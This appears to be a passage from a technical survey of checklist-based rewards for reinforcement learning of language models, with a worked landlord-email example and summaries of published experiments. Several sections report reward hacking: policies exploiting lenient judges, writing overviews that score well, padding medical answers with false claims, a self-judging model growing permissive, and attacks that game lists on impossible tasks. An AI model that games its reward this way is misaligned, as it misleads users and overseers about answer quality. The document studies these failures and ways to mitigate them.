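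## How an error in the list becomes an error in the reward

Training compares responses to the same instruction, so an error in a checklist matters only if it changes how those responses compare. Let $p_i$ be the share of a group of $N$ responses that pass item $i$. Subtracting the group's mean pass rate $\bar{P}$ from the pass rate of response $y$ gives

$$P(y) - \bar{P} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\,[a_i(y) - p_i]$$

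Each item adds $(1-p_i)/n$ to the responses that pass it and subtracts $p_i/n$ from those that fail it, whether or not the user wanted the item.

### Four emails to the landlord

Suppose the policy writes four emails and the judge answers every question correctly. Email A meets all nine requirements on the reference list but doesn't thank the landlord. Email B thanks the landlord but invents a lease clause about urgent repairs. Email C's only fault is that it is curt, and email D's only fault is that it leaves out the asthma. Neither C nor D thanks the landlord.

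| Email | Passed on G1–G9 | Difference from mean | Passed on R1–R9 | Difference from mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8/9 | +0.056 | 9/9 | +0.083 |
| B | 9/9 | +0.167 | 8/9 | −0.028 |
| C | 6/9 | −0.167 | 8/9 | −0.028 |
| D | 7/9 | −0.056 | 8/9 | −0.028 |

The generated list gives B the highest reward. GRPO calculates each email's advantage by subtracting the group's mean reward from the email's reward and dividing the difference by the group's standard deviation. B's advantage is +1.34 with the generated list and −0.58 with the reference list. Training on the generated list would therefore make emails with the false clause more likely.

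The next table shows where the generated list's differences come from. Dividing each total by nine gives the figure above.

| Item | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| G5 (asthma) | +0.25 | +0.25 | +0.25 | −0.75 |
| G6 (polite) | +0.25 | +0.25 | −0.75 | +0.25 |
| G8 (courteous) | +0.25 | +0.25 | −0.75 | +0.25 |
| G9 (thanks) | −0.25 | +0.75 | −0.25 | −0.25 |
| G1–G4 and G7 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | +0.50 | +1.50 | −1.50 | −0.50 |

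### What each error does

B loses no points for the invented clause because the list has no item about invented facts. Adding R8 would only tie A and B at 9 of 10 items each, since A would still lose a point for not thanking the landlord. Removing G9 instead would tie them at 8 of 8. A scores higher than B only with both repairs.

The generated list lacks R9 as well, but this has no effect here because all four emails are ready to send.

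The repeated item penalizes C twice for one fault, so C ranks behind D even though each fails one requirement on the reference list. Removing G8 would bring them level at 6 of 8. *Not All Criteria Matter* gives an example in which repetition changes which response wins. One response explains both the benefits and the drawbacks of longer hours, but a less informative one scores higher because its recommendation satisfies three overlapping items.

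A vague item gives credit to responses that almost meet the intended requirement. Suppose G5 were "Does the email explain why the repair is urgent?" D, which says that the flat is freezing, would pass without mentioning the asthma, and its difference from the mean would rise from −0.056 to +0.028, the same as A's.

Items can also give misleading credit when they depend on one another, and *Mitigating False Credit Propagation* (2026) points out that a plain sum doesn't account for this. If the tenant has no heating, an email that asks the landlord to fix the dishwasher by Friday fails R3 but still gets credit under R4 for a deadline that doesn't help the tenant.

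Finally, G1 to G4 and G7 add nothing to the differences, because all four emails pass them. In *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory*, between 52 and 81 percent of items likewise got the same verdict for every response in a group. Adding such items makes the raw differences smaller by increasing $n$, but dividing by the standard deviation undoes this. With the pass rate as the reward, their main drawback in GRPO is the extra judging.

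### Other ways to combine the same answers

Importance weights are the most familiar alternative to counting items equally. For example, the generator could give G9 a weight of 25, the two tone items and the word limit 50 each, and every other item 100. All-or-nothing scoring is another alternative.

A third is DIVA (discriminative variance weighting), from the team behind TICK. Cook, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2026), in *Check Your Work*, designed it to give more weight to items that separate the candidate responses. For yes/no answers, the variance of item $i$ within the group is

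$$V_i = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{y}\,[a_i(y)-p_i]^2 = p_i(1-p_i)$$

and the reward is

$$D(y) = \frac{\sum_i (V_i+\varepsilon)\,a_i(y)}{\sum_i (V_i+\varepsilon)}$$

The variance is 0 if every response passes or every response fails, and it peaks at 0.25 when half pass. The small constant $\varepsilon$ prevents division by zero when every item has zero variance. DIVA recalculates the weights for each group and does not use any importance weights the generator assigned.

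The table shows the GRPO advantages for the four emails, with a negligible $\varepsilon$.

| List and scoring rule | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generated, pass rate | +0.45 | +1.34 | −1.34 | −0.45 |
| Generated, importance weights | +0.77 | +1.21 | −0.99 | −0.99 |
| Generated, all-or-nothing | −0.58 | +1.73 | −0.58 | −0.58 |
| Generated, DIVA | +0.45 | +1.34 | −1.34 | −0.45 |
| Reference, pass rate | +1.73 | −0.58 | −0.58 | −0.58 |

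B comes first under every rule applied to the generated list because it passes every item A passes and one more. No rule that gives credit for passing items can put A ahead. The same holds for more elaborate rules, such as the method in *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory*, which estimates each response's quality from its whole pattern of answers. The researchers prove that passing an extra item always raises this estimate if nothing else changes.

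Importance weights narrow the gap between A and B, because a mistake with a low weight does less harm. But the generator that wrongly listed thanking the landlord as a requirement also sets that item's weight, and could just as easily set it to 80. Correlation-aware weights, covered in an earlier section, can reduce the effect of G8 but can't add R8.

### Averaging against all-or-nothing scoring

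With the reference list, all-or-nothing scoring gives these four emails the same GRPO advantages as the pass rate, because A passes every item and the others each fail one. The two rules differ much more when the list is wrong. G9 lowers A's reward by one-ninth of the maximum under averaging, but to 0 under the all-or-nothing rule, so A scores no higher than the curt email. If no email thanked the landlord, G9 would not affect the differences in pass rate, but every all-or-nothing reward would be 0.

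In return, all-or-nothing scoring prevents a response from making up for a serious failure with easy passes, which a weighted average allows. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* describes this weakness of weighted averages and uses a compromise called conjunctive grouping, in which several items earn credit only if the response passes all of them. Grouping the heating repair with its deadline would fix the dishwasher example. Grouping G6 and G8 would make politeness count once, though it would not help with G9.

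Judge errors affect the two rules differently. Suppose the judge uses the reference list and has an independent 5 percent chance of getting each answer wrong. Under the all-or-nothing rule, A gets its reward 63 percent of the time, and D gets one by mistake 3 percent of the time.

Averaging is more forgiving, but longer lists don't make a single failure easier to detect. With nine items, A passes 0.9 more items than D on average, and the standard deviation of that difference is also about 0.9. With 30 items, the average difference is still 0.9, but the standard deviation rises to 1.7. The extra items make the overall pass rate less noisy, but they also make each requirement a smaller part of it.

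Dash and colleagues analyze this tradeoff by comparing a checklist with a single overall pass/fail judgment. They call the difference between a response's true pass rate and its true all-or-nothing score the relaxation gap, $\Delta$. For D on the reference list, it is 8/9. Let $s$ and $t$ be the judge's chances of correctly answering "yes" and "no" to an item, and let $t_0$ be the chance that the overall judgment correctly rejects a failing response. If the judge's errors are independent, the checklist is guaranteed to give a training update at least as close to the ideal one for a failing response when

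$$\left[1-t+(s+t-1)\Delta\right]^2+\frac{1}{4n}\le 1-t_0$$

The squared term is the error from partial credit, and $1/(4n)$ is an upper limit on the noise left after averaging. With $s=t=0.95$ and nine items, the left side is 0.75 for a response like D, which fails one item. The guarantee therefore applies only if the overall judgment would wrongly accept such responses at least 75 percent of the time. For a response that fails six items, this threshold drops to 15 percent. The case for averaging is therefore strongest when bad responses fail many items.

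This analysis probably overstates the drawbacks of averaging, because it subtracts the same baseline from both kinds of reward. GRPO subtracts each group's own mean, which removes any partial credit that all the responses share. The analysis also assumes the list is correct, because it derives the ideal update from passing every item. Averaging can reduce noise in the judge's answers, but a perfect judge would still rank B first on G1 to G9.

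### When DIVA would magnify a bad item

In the example, DIVA gives the same advantages as the pass rate. It drops the five items that every email passes, which don't affect GRPO's advantages anyway, and the other four have the same variance because each splits the group three to one. DIVA changes GRPO's advantages only when some items split the group more evenly than others.

Suppose that in a larger group of 16 emails, eight thank the landlord and one threatens legal action. G9, which checks for thanks, gets a weight of 0.25, and G7, which checks that the email doesn't threaten legal action, gets 0.059, so G9 counts 4.3 times as much. If one email thanks the landlord and threatens to sue, and another does neither but is otherwise identical, they have the same pass rate, but DIVA scores the one with the threat higher.

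Items that split the group already have more influence on the pass rate, because they contribute more to the spread of scores. An item's own contribution to the variance of the reward is its squared weight times $V_i$. With equal weights, G9 contributes 4.3 times as much as G7. Under DIVA, it contributes $4.3^3$, or about 78 times as much.

The weight of an invented item can also grow as the policy learns to satisfy it. If one email in 16 thanks the landlord at the start of training, DIVA would give G9 a weight of 0.059. That weight would rise until half of the emails include thanks, then fall as more do.

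Unreliable answers have a similar effect. If every email is polite but the judge wrongly fails one in five at random, G6 gets a weight of 0.16 when it should have none. *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* tested this by corrupting verdicts on a fixed 30 percent of the items in each dataset and comparing the resulting advantages with those from clean pass rates, on a scale where 100 means they point in the same direction. At the middle of three corruption levels, the pass rate scored 35 to 50 across four datasets and DIVA scored 24 to 39. The comparison favors the pass rate because its clean advantages are the target, but without corruption DIVA was only 3 to 6 points behind. On the same scale, the generated landlord list scores 26 against the reference list even with a perfect judge.

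Cook and colleagues report an 11.8 percent improvement in win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 with Qwen3-8B, and better results than overall reward models and earlier checklist methods. That result is for checklists and DIVA together, so it doesn't show how much the weighting contributed. *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* reports a less favorable independent comparison, in which the researchers trained Qwen3.5-4B on four datasets and then measured the average share of available points it earned.

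| Reward | Points earned (percent) |
|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 70.0 |
| Weighted average | 73.8 |
| DIVA | 73.1 |
| POW3R | 74.7 |

A gap of 0.7 points is weak evidence against DIVA, because the points depend on importance weights that DIVA ignores and each method had only one training run. POW3R keeps the importance weights and adjusts them by how much each item varies within the group. Even this more cautious method can backfire. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) found that, on unfamiliar medical prompts, a stronger judge scored responses from training with POW3R below those from training without reweighting.

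Limiting the adjustment would reduce the risk. *RuACT* (2026) uses a simplified version of POW3R that multiplies each importance weight by $1+2p_i(1-p_i)$, so no weight rises by more than 50 percent. In the group of 16, with equal starting weights, thanks would count 1.3 times as much as the absence of a legal threat, instead of 4.3 times.

*MetaRubric* (2026) gives more weight to the kinds of items that the policy fails most often. It pools items with similar roles, because failures on one item are too rare to guide its weight. This could help a policy that keeps failing to account for the asthma, but frequent failure can also mean that the items are impossible to satisfy or invented.

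Variance weighting seems safest after someone has removed invented items from the checklist and checked that the judge answers the rest reliably. It also needs a minimum weight for items that catch rare but serious failures.

### Errors in the list and errors by the judge

The judge answered every item correctly in the four-email example, so the wrong ranking came entirely from the list. A judge error is a wrong answer to a valid item. If D said the daughter had been "unwell" and the judge accepted this as a mention of asthma, all four emails would pass G5. The advantages would be the same as if the list had no item about asthma. The rewards alone can't show which of the two errors occurred.

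To tell them apart, one can keep the list fixed and change the judge. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* compares the judge used in training with a panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. The prompts, responses, items and scoring formula stay the same, so any difference in reward must come from the judges. The table compares two possible training judges with the panel's majority on responses from an untrained policy.

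| Judge and subject | Agreement (percent) | Wrong "yes" (percent) | Wrong "no" (percent) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, medicine | 82.9 | 10.3 | 6.8 |
| GPT-4o-mini, science | 75.8 | 19.8 | 4.4 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, medicine | 92.1 | 4.8 | 3.2 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, science | 92.1 | 5.5 | 2.4 |

Both judges make more mistakes in the response's favor than against it, and a policy can learn to look for such mistakes.

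To find errors in the list, the researchers had the strong panel repeat its comparison without the list. With the list, the panel preferred a trained medical model to its starting version on 85.8 percent of prompts, but without it, the panel preferred the starting version on 78.4 percent. The same three models made both comparisons, so a weak judge can't explain the reversal.

Judges without a list can be biased too, for example toward shorter answers. But the trained model also lost 0.85 points on a seven-point scale for factual correctness, which is harder to attribute to such a bias. An analysis of the items suggests that the lists gave too little weight to items like R8, which check correctness or rule out unwanted content. These items carried only 9 percent of the weight, while about 90 percent went to items that reward a response for containing something.

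Asking the same judge again takes less work but finds only inconsistency. A judge that always accepts "unwell" for "asthma" would pass this test. In *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory*, GPT-5.5 judged the same responses on the same items three times, and any two of its answers agreed about 95 percent of the time. But only 71 percent of response pairs with different scores kept the same order when the judge repeated its work. Small rates of disagreement can change many rankings when the scores are close.

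A judge can also distort the reward without getting any answer wrong. *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* considers judges that give graded scores. If a judge gives 0.95 for a pass and 0.05 for a failure on one item, but 0.6 and 0.4 on another, the first item affects the reward 4.5 times as much as the second, even if both have equal weights. Converting the scores to "yes" and "no" removes this imbalance but produces more ties.

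People can check a small sample by hand to see whether a wrong ranking comes from the list or the judge. They answer the generated items for each response and compare their answers with the judge's. If correcting the answers fixes the ranking, the error came from the judge. If the ranking is still wrong, they apply a reference list to the same responses and look for the items that change the order. The RubricBench comparison in the previous section used this approach, and replacing the list changed accuracy far more than replacing the judge.

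Some errors involve both the checklist and the judge. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* sorted 53,447 cases in which a training judge gave credit and all three panel members refused it. In 33 percent, the item had several parts and the judge accepted a response that was missing one, despite instructions to require them all. In another 21 percent, the judge accepted a response that was merely on the right topic. Either a better judge or atomic, precisely worded items would reduce these mistakes.

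## What training on generated checklists has shown

Most published training runs change the checklists, the judge and the data at the same time. The most informative runs keep the policy, prompts and judge the same and change only how the generator writes the checklists.

### Direct and candidate-based lists

In *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models*, Viswanathan and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct once on directly generated checklists and once on RLCF's candidate-based ones.

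The policy generated two responses to each instruction. A 72-billion-parameter judge scored each response from 0 to 100 on each checklist item 25 times, and the researchers averaged those scores. If a program could check the item, the program's result counted as much as the judge's average. The response with the higher weighted average across items became the preferred response for DPO. The researchers kept only the 40 percent of pairs that differed most on at least one item.

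The trained models were tested on IFEval, InFoBench and FollowBench. IFEval has 541 prompts with instructions that a program can check, such as length limits and forbidden words. The other two benchmarks appeared in earlier sections.

| Lists used for training | IFEval | InFoBench | FollowBench, share of constraints met | FollowBench, all constraints met |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 77.3 | 78.1 | 82.6 | 71.4 |
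| Direct | 76.9 | 84.3 | 82.5 | 72.8 |
| Candidate-based | 78.6 | 84.1 | 84.4 | 75.3 |

The IFEval figure for direct lists is probably too high. It is meant to be the average of four scores, but the four printed scores average 75.8. If those four scores are right, training on direct lists lowered the result by 1.5 points instead of 0.4.

Direct and candidate-based lists tied on InFoBench, whose questions mostly concern explicit requests, and direct lists cover those well. ArmoRM, a reward model that uses no lists, also brought the policy to 83.5 on that benchmark, so InFoBench may not be very sensitive to list quality. On FollowBench, candidate-based lists were 2.5 points ahead on the all-constraints measure. This advantage is plausible but uncertain, since the table shows only one trained model per method.

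Viswanathan and colleagues suggest that the candidate-based lists are simply better, or that they give the policy more information. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct had already learned to follow instructions, so a list that repeats the instruction adds little. Training the base version of the model on both kinds of list would help distinguish between these explanations.

The gains from candidate-based lists were largest on instructions with many constraints. The share of FollowBench responses that met every constraint rose from 87.4 to 88.6 percent on instructions with one constraint, and from 54.4 to 61.8 percent on those with five. The policy improved most on content constraints, from 60.0 to 66.4 percent. Mentioning the daughter's asthma is a constraint of this kind, and a model can easily leave it out of an otherwise good email.

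### The same judge without a list

Viswanathan and colleagues also had the 72B judge score whole responses without a checklist. Training on those scores lowered the starting model's FollowBench all-constraints result to 70.3. Training with checklists but no checking programs gave 73.8, so the checklists helped even without the programs, at least on this benchmark.

Reward models did better on more general requests. After training with the reward model Skywork, the policy's length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval was 41.5 percent, compared with 37.1 percent after RLCF and 36.2 percent before training. But training with Skywork lowered the all-constraints result on FollowBench to 69.5. The paper's title is therefore fair for instructions with several explicit constraints but too strong as a general claim.

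Accuracy in picking preferred responses predicted these results poorly. ArmoRM beat the checklists in three of RewardBench's four categories, yet training with it lowered the FollowBench result to 70.4. The checklists were weakest on RewardBench's safety pairs, where they scored 71.4 percent compared with Skywork's 93.0, and Viswanathan and colleagues warn that RLCF is not a substitute for safety training.

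### Five kinds of list and three policies

For RubricArmor, Yang and colleagues compared five ways of writing checklists. They used each method to generate checklists for 2,000 WildChat queries and trained three policies on them with GRPO. GPT-4.1 judged the trained policies.

The table shows style-corrected win rates on Arena-Hard, a set of difficult user requests. The judging accuracy is the nine-set average from the section on missing items. The last column averages the gains of the three policies on AlpacaEval, corrected for length.

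| Lists | Judging accuracy | Arena-Hard, Qwen2.5-3B | Arena-Hard, Qwen2.5-7B | Arena-Hard, Qwen3-4B | Average AlpacaEval gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | – | 26.6 | 53.5 | 72.0 | – |
| Plain request | 70.1 | 28.1 | 54.1 | 72.5 | 1.9 |
| TICK | 71.0 | 28.1 | 53.2 | 71.2 | 1.4 |
| RocketEval | 73.0 | 28.8 | 55.2 | 74.0 | 2.2 |
| *Chasing the Tail* | 74.0 | 28.3 | 55.0 | 73.5 | 4.0 |
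| RubricArmor | 77.1 | 29.2 | 56.6 | 75.6 | 5.3 |

TICK's lists raised the smallest policy's Arena-Hard score by 1.6 points and slightly lowered the scores of the other two policies. Lists from the plain request did a little better on average, although they were slightly worse for judging. RubricArmor's lists were the best for both judging and training. Judging accuracy seems to roughly predict how useful lists will be for training, but not precisely enough to choose between methods a point or two apart.

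The gains from training were small compared with the differences in judging accuracy. RubricArmor's lists were 7.0 points more accurate than those from the plain request, but training on them led to Arena-Hard scores only 2.3 points higher on average. Chance in the training runs could explain part of a gap that size.

Length accounts for much of the raw improvement on AlpacaEval. With RubricArmor's lists, the 7B policy's win rate rose by 11.9 points before correcting for length and 4.7 points after. With the lists from *Chasing the Tail*, the gains were 12.3 and 3.0 points. Training on either set of lists evidently made the policy's responses longer as well as better.

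### Why RRD's reward gains are hard to compare

Shen and colleagues tested RRD by training Qwen3-4B and Llama 3.1 8B on 4,000 WildChat prompts. With RRD's whitened weights, the reward rose by 150 to 160 percent for Qwen and 55 to 60 percent for Llama. With the earlier list methods, it rose by 10 to 20 percent.

These figures appear to measure each policy on the lists from its own method, since the paper doesn't mention a shared list for scoring them. If so, the percentages depend heavily on how hard those lists were before training. A reward that rises by 150 percent must begin at no more than 40 percent of its maximum, while a reward that begins at 85 percent of the maximum can rise by at most 18 percent.

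RRD's splitting step is designed to produce difficult lists. The large percentages show that the policies learned to satisfy many of the new items, but not whether the responses improved more than they would have with other lists.

Scores on outside benchmarks allow a fairer comparison. BiGGen Bench tests a range of general abilities using specific criteria for each task. HealthBench Hard is the difficult part of HealthBench.

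| Reward | BiGGen, Qwen | BiGGen, Llama | HealthBench Hard, Qwen | HealthBench Hard, Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 77.9 | 67.0 | 55.9 | 37.1 |
| Judge without a list | 78.5 | 66.3 | 57.0 | 44.1 |
| List written with responses in view | 79.2 | 66.9 | 59.3 | 47.2 |
| *Chasing the Tail* | 78.6 | 67.3 | 58.7 | 47.5 |
| RRD, equal weights | 81.3 | 68.6 | 60.1 | 47.6 |
| RRD, whitened weights | 82.8 | 71.1 | 61.7 | 49.3 |

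RRD still scores highest in every column, but its lead is much smaller than the reward curves suggest. With whitened weights, it beats an ordinary response-informed list by 2.1 to 4.2 points. For Llama on HealthBench Hard, training with the ordinary list gained 10.1 points, compared with 12.2 for RRD.

With equal weights, RRD gained only 0.4 to 2.1 points over the ordinary list, so whitening contributed more than splitting and filtering in three of the four columns. This is surprising because whitening changed accuracy very little in Qian and colleagues' separate test. Repeated runs would show whether the effect is real.

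Both benchmarks score responses against specific criteria, which may favor a policy that has learned to include more. Qwen's completeness score on HealthBench Hard rose by 12.5 points, one of its largest gains. RRD's published lists often require extra material, and neither benchmark score in the table is corrected for length.

Training on the ordinary lists also lowered Llama's safety score on BiGGen, from 70.1 to 61.0 with lists written with responses in view and to 60.8 with *Chasing the Tail*. The score stayed at about 71 with RRD's whitened weights and with a judge that used no list. The drop fits RubricBench's finding that generated lists often reward compliance when the model should refuse.

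### Changing the list and the judge separately

For Soft-SVeRL, Dash and colleagues used prompts whose constraints a program can check exactly, so they could compare training on generated checklists with training on the true constraints. They used GRPO to train a version of Command R7B, a model with about 7 billion parameters, on prompts from a set of 56,339.

Training with DeepSeek-R1's checklists raised the policy's IFEval score from 73.9 to 84.2 with GPT-OSS-20B as the judge, and to 85.0 with the larger GPT-OSS-120B. Training with a reward from the exact program raised it to 88.9, so the generated checklists achieved about three-quarters of that gain with the larger judge.

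These gains are much larger than RLCF's on the same benchmark, but the test was also easier because the training prompts used the same 25 kinds of constraint as IFEval. RLCF trained on ordinary conversations.

In shorter runs of 200 steps, the researchers changed the source of the lists and the judge independently.

| Source of the lists | IFEval, 20B judge | IFEval, 120B judge |
|---|---|---|
| The policy before training | 75.1 | 81.0 |
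| DeepSeek-R1 | 82.4 | 84.0 |
| True constraints | 85.9 | 86.6 |

Better lists helped with both judges, especially the weaker one. Replacing the policy's own lists with DeepSeek-R1's added 7.3 points with the 20B judge and 3.0 with the 120B judge. Switching to the 120B judge added 5.9 points with the policy's lists but only 0.7 with the true constraints. Clear, correct items are probably easier to judge, so improving the list also reduces the judge's mistakes.

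Even a good checklist may not help if the judge is too weak. When the untrained policy judged responses using DeepSeek-R1's checklists, its score stayed at 73.8.

The remaining gap between DeepSeek-R1's lists and the true constraints overstates the errors in the lists, because IFEval checks only constraints that a program can verify. For example, a generated item about whether an essay answers the question can improve the essay without changing its IFEval score.

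Dash and colleagues also trained the policy with a single pass/fail judgment of each response. Compared with this overall judgment, checklists gave a higher IFEval score with the 20B judge (84.2 against 80.8) but a slightly lower one with the 120B judge (85.0 against 85.6). These results partly support their prediction, described in the previous section, that checklists would help most when overall judgments are unreliable.

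When the 20B judge assessed whole responses from the untrained policy, it accepted only 48 percent of those that met every constraint. When it assessed each constraint separately, it marked 87 percent of the constraints that were met as met. Some of the rejected responses may have had faults that the program doesn't check. For example, a judge may reject a list of two science fiction books that includes *1984* because it classifies the novel as political fiction, while the program checks only that the list has two books.

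### Overviews instead of responses

In early RLCF experiments, the policy sometimes wrote an overview of a response instead of the response itself. For the landlord instruction, it might write, "The email politely asks for the heating to be repaired by Friday, mentions the daughter's asthma and makes no legal threats."

The user can't send this to anyone. But a lenient judge might fail it on only two of the items G1 to G9, because it isn't an email and doesn't thank the landlord. It would then score 7/9, higher than the 6/9 for email C in the previous section, which was curt but usable.

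Viswanathan and colleagues responded by adding the same item to every list, with the maximum weight of 100. It requires a response to address the request directly, without excessive or off-topic information, and to match the tone and context the instruction calls for. The item combines at least two requirements, so it isn't atomic by the researchers' own standard. A judge that considers only the tone might still pass an overview.

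The item's influence also depends on the rest of the list. The five items on the dyspraxia list in the section on sample responses have a total weight of 420, so the universal item would contribute 19 percent of the score, and an overview that failed only that item could still get 81 percent. The main experiments don't include a run without the universal item, so it is unclear how much it helped.

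### Higher scores and worse medical answers

*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* reports a case in which a policy satisfied its checklists while its responses got worse. The policy was Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, trained on 12,519 medical prompts with GPT-OSS-120B as the judge. A panel of stronger models preferred the trained model on 85.8 percent of prompts when judging with the checklists, but preferred the original model on 78.4 percent when judging without them.

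Those lists came from RubricHub, so language models, not doctors, wrote them. This makes the result direct evidence about generated lists, although the items tested medical content.

The panel also rated the responses on seven-point scales, without using the lists.

| Quality | Change after training |
|---|---|
| Completeness | +1.07 |
| Factual correctness | −0.85 |
| Overall quality | −1.02 |
| Relevance | −1.10 |
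| Conciseness | −2.91 |

About 90 percent of the checklists' weight was on items that require content, such as facts, disclaimers or formatting, and the results of training matched this weighting. The pass rate on these items rose from 27.6 to 42.5 percent during training, while the pass rate on items that check for errors or unwanted content fell from 51.6 to 49.6 percent. Responses became longer and made more factual claims, including more false ones.

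Longer responses aren't necessarily less accurate, and the researchers note that their evidence is only correlational. Retraining with more weight on correctness, or with added checklist items that penalize irrelevant material, would test the explanation directly.

Asking physicians to write the lists might not solve the problem. Physicians wrote HealthBench's criteria, and 76 percent of the weight there is also on items that reward content. When the researchers repeated their comparison using HealthBench's lists, they found the same kind of disagreement. People, like models, find it easier to list facts that an answer should mention than to foresee every way it could mislead a patient.

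### When the judge is the weak point

The researchers also trained policies with a much weaker judge, GPT-4o-mini. At regular checkpoints, they took the items that the judge had just begun to mark as passed and measured the share of those items' weight that all three panel members rejected. This share rose during training from 39 to 65 percent for the medical policy and from 63 to 75 percent for a policy trained on science prompts. With GPT-OSS-120B as the judge, it stayed between 15 and 28 percent, with no upward trend.

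On HealthBench, the medical policy trained with GPT-4o-mini as the judge reached its best score at step 200. By step 450 it had lost a quarter of its improvement, although its training reward was still rising. The policy trained with the stronger judge kept improving until the end of training.

Both policies scored lower than the original model when the panel judged without lists, but the declines were smaller with the stronger judge. Overall quality fell by 0.95 points on the medical prompts, compared with 2.26 with GPT-4o-mini as the judge, and by 0.31 points on the science prompts, compared with 1.65. A better judge therefore reduces the problem but doesn't remove the part caused by the list.

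**A signal for when to stop.** Using three frontier models to check every item is expensive, so the researchers proposed a test that needs only the policy. They put the list $C$ into the prompt $x$, sample responses $y$, and compare how probable the policy finds those responses with and without the list:

$$\Delta = \mathrm{mean}\left[\frac{\log \pi(y\mid x)-\log \pi(y\mid x,C)}{|y|}\right]$$

Here $|y|$ is the length of the response in tokens. $\Delta$ is normally negative, and it moves toward 0 as the policy learns to write the same response without the list as it would with it. In all four main runs, $\Delta$ closely followed the reward the panel would have given, with correlations between 0.91 and 0.97. $\Delta$ peaked within 100 steps of the peak in the panel's reward, while GPT-4o-mini's reward was not useful as a warning.

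This signal can show that a policy has stopped learning to satisfy its checklist, but not that the checklist is wrong. For the medical model with the stronger judge, $\Delta$ kept rising to the final checkpoint, yet the panel rated that model worse than the original.

The most extreme judge failure occurred when Dash and colleagues used one model as both policy and judge and updated it in both roles. The model could raise its reward by writing better responses or by answering "yes" more often as the judge. Its IFEval score fell from 73.9 to 55.1 in 400 steps as its judging became more permissive.

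Three changes made self-judging more stable. The model also trained on judging checklist items with known answers and on judging its own recent responses, and the training objective penalized "yes" answers on responses that had failed part of the checklist. The best version scored 77.0 after 100 steps, a modest improvement over the starting model, but it still needed labeled examples.

### Tasks with no honest full answer

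Missing checklist items are especially dangerous when a user demands something no honest response can provide. *ImpossibleRubrics*, which Qin and colleagues published in September 2026, has 169 such tasks. The user might ask for a citation that the supplied documents don't contain, build the question on a false premise, or demand one definite answer when the sources conflict. Another 48 tasks look similar but have an answer, so researchers can check whether a checklist rewards refusing even when an answer exists.

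On 45 especially difficult tasks, a model trying to exploit the checklists succeeded with at least 36 percent of every generator's lists, and with 98 percent of Claude Haiku 4.5's. On the broader set of 150 tasks, the rates were 8 to 26 percent. The rates were much higher on the 45 tasks because Qin and colleagues chose ones on which attackers had already exploited the lists of at least two of three reference generators.

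Choosing difficult tasks also exaggerates the results for some generators, because it favors tasks on which they happened to write a bad list. When Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote new lists for the same 45 tasks, its average rate fell from 98 to 82 percent, and Claude Sonnet 4.6's fell from 96 to 82 percent.

A fixed list that rewarded any decisive answer was exploitable on 64 percent of the difficult tasks, and seven of the eleven generators did worse than that in the first test.

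As the section on missing items described, changing only the model that checked the answers moved the rate of exploitable lists between 33.3 and 75.6 percent. Such a rate therefore means little unless readers know which model checked the answers and what rules it followed.

Qin and colleagues used a strong model as the attacker, which could read the list and write an answer to fit it. They did not train a policy, which normally can't see the list and would have to find such an answer by trial and error. If the policy never found one, the fault in the list would do no harm.

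The definition of exploitation also includes ties, where the dishonest answer and the honest one score the same and training favors neither. But in the ivermectin example, the false answer scored far higher than the honest one, so a policy that wrote it even occasionally would quickly learn to write it more often.

### Rubric Dropout

Researchers can also change how they use a list during training. For *Rubric Dropout*, Yang and colleagues randomly remove some of a list's items from the reward at each training step. They score all the responses to a prompt on the same remaining items, because scores on different items wouldn't be comparable. If $m_i$ is 1 for an item that stays and 0 for one that drops out, the reward is

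$$\tilde{W}(y)=\frac{\sum_i m_i\,w_i\,a_i(y)}{\sum_i m_i\,w_i}$$

At least three items always stay, and the next step uses a new random selection. The judge still answers every item, so the method needs no extra calls.

Dropout mainly addresses judge errors on broad items that a policy can satisfy easily. For example, many checklists include an item on whether the response is well organized. If the judge passes any response with a neat bulleted summary, the policy can learn to add one every time. Dropout makes the reward for adding these summaries less consistent, which should make the behavior harder to learn.

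Yang and colleagues trained Qwen3 models of three sizes on RubricHub's lists, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. They tested the models on other prompts with a stronger judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6. The table shows that judge's average scores between training steps 400 and 600.

| Model and training data | No dropout | About 30% dropped | About 50% dropped |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8B, medicine | 28.2 | 29.2 | 30.1 |
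| 4B, medicine | 23.2 | 23.9 | 26.2 |
| 1.7B, medicine | 16.3 | 18.0 | 16.3 |
| 8B, science | 50.4 | 56.8 | 57.4 |
| 4B, science | 41.6 | 47.0 | 43.7 |
| 1.7B, science | 34.4 | 36.8 | 37.8 |

At least one dropout setting beat ordinary training in every row, though the better setting varied and most of the gains in medicine were small. The policies trained with dropout still earned almost the same reward on the full training checklists, so the improvement didn't come from learning less.

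Dropout reduced the decline but didn't prevent it. The 8B science model's score fell 21.5 points from its peak without dropout and 16.4 points with half of the items dropped. Stopping early would have helped more in this case, because the model without dropout had peaked at 67.5. But finding that peak requires a stronger judge or another reliable signal, which dropout doesn't need.

The landlord example shows why dropout can't fix a checklist that is missing an item. Email B, which contains the invented lease clause, passes every item that the truthful email A passes, and also passes G9 by thanking the landlord. If each step randomly drops three of the nine items, the emails tie in the third of steps that drop G9, and B scores higher in the rest. A never scores higher, because no selection from G1 to G9 can include an item about invented facts.

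Duplicate items cause a different problem. If each item drops out independently half the time, the two tone items, G6 and G8, are both absent only a quarter of the time, so the policy usually still gets a reward for politeness. Yang and colleagues' Block Dropout groups items with similar meanings and removes each group together, so G6 and G8 would both be absent half the time. At the same dropout rate, this improved the stronger judge's scores further, but G6 and G8 still count politeness twice whenever they stay in the reward.
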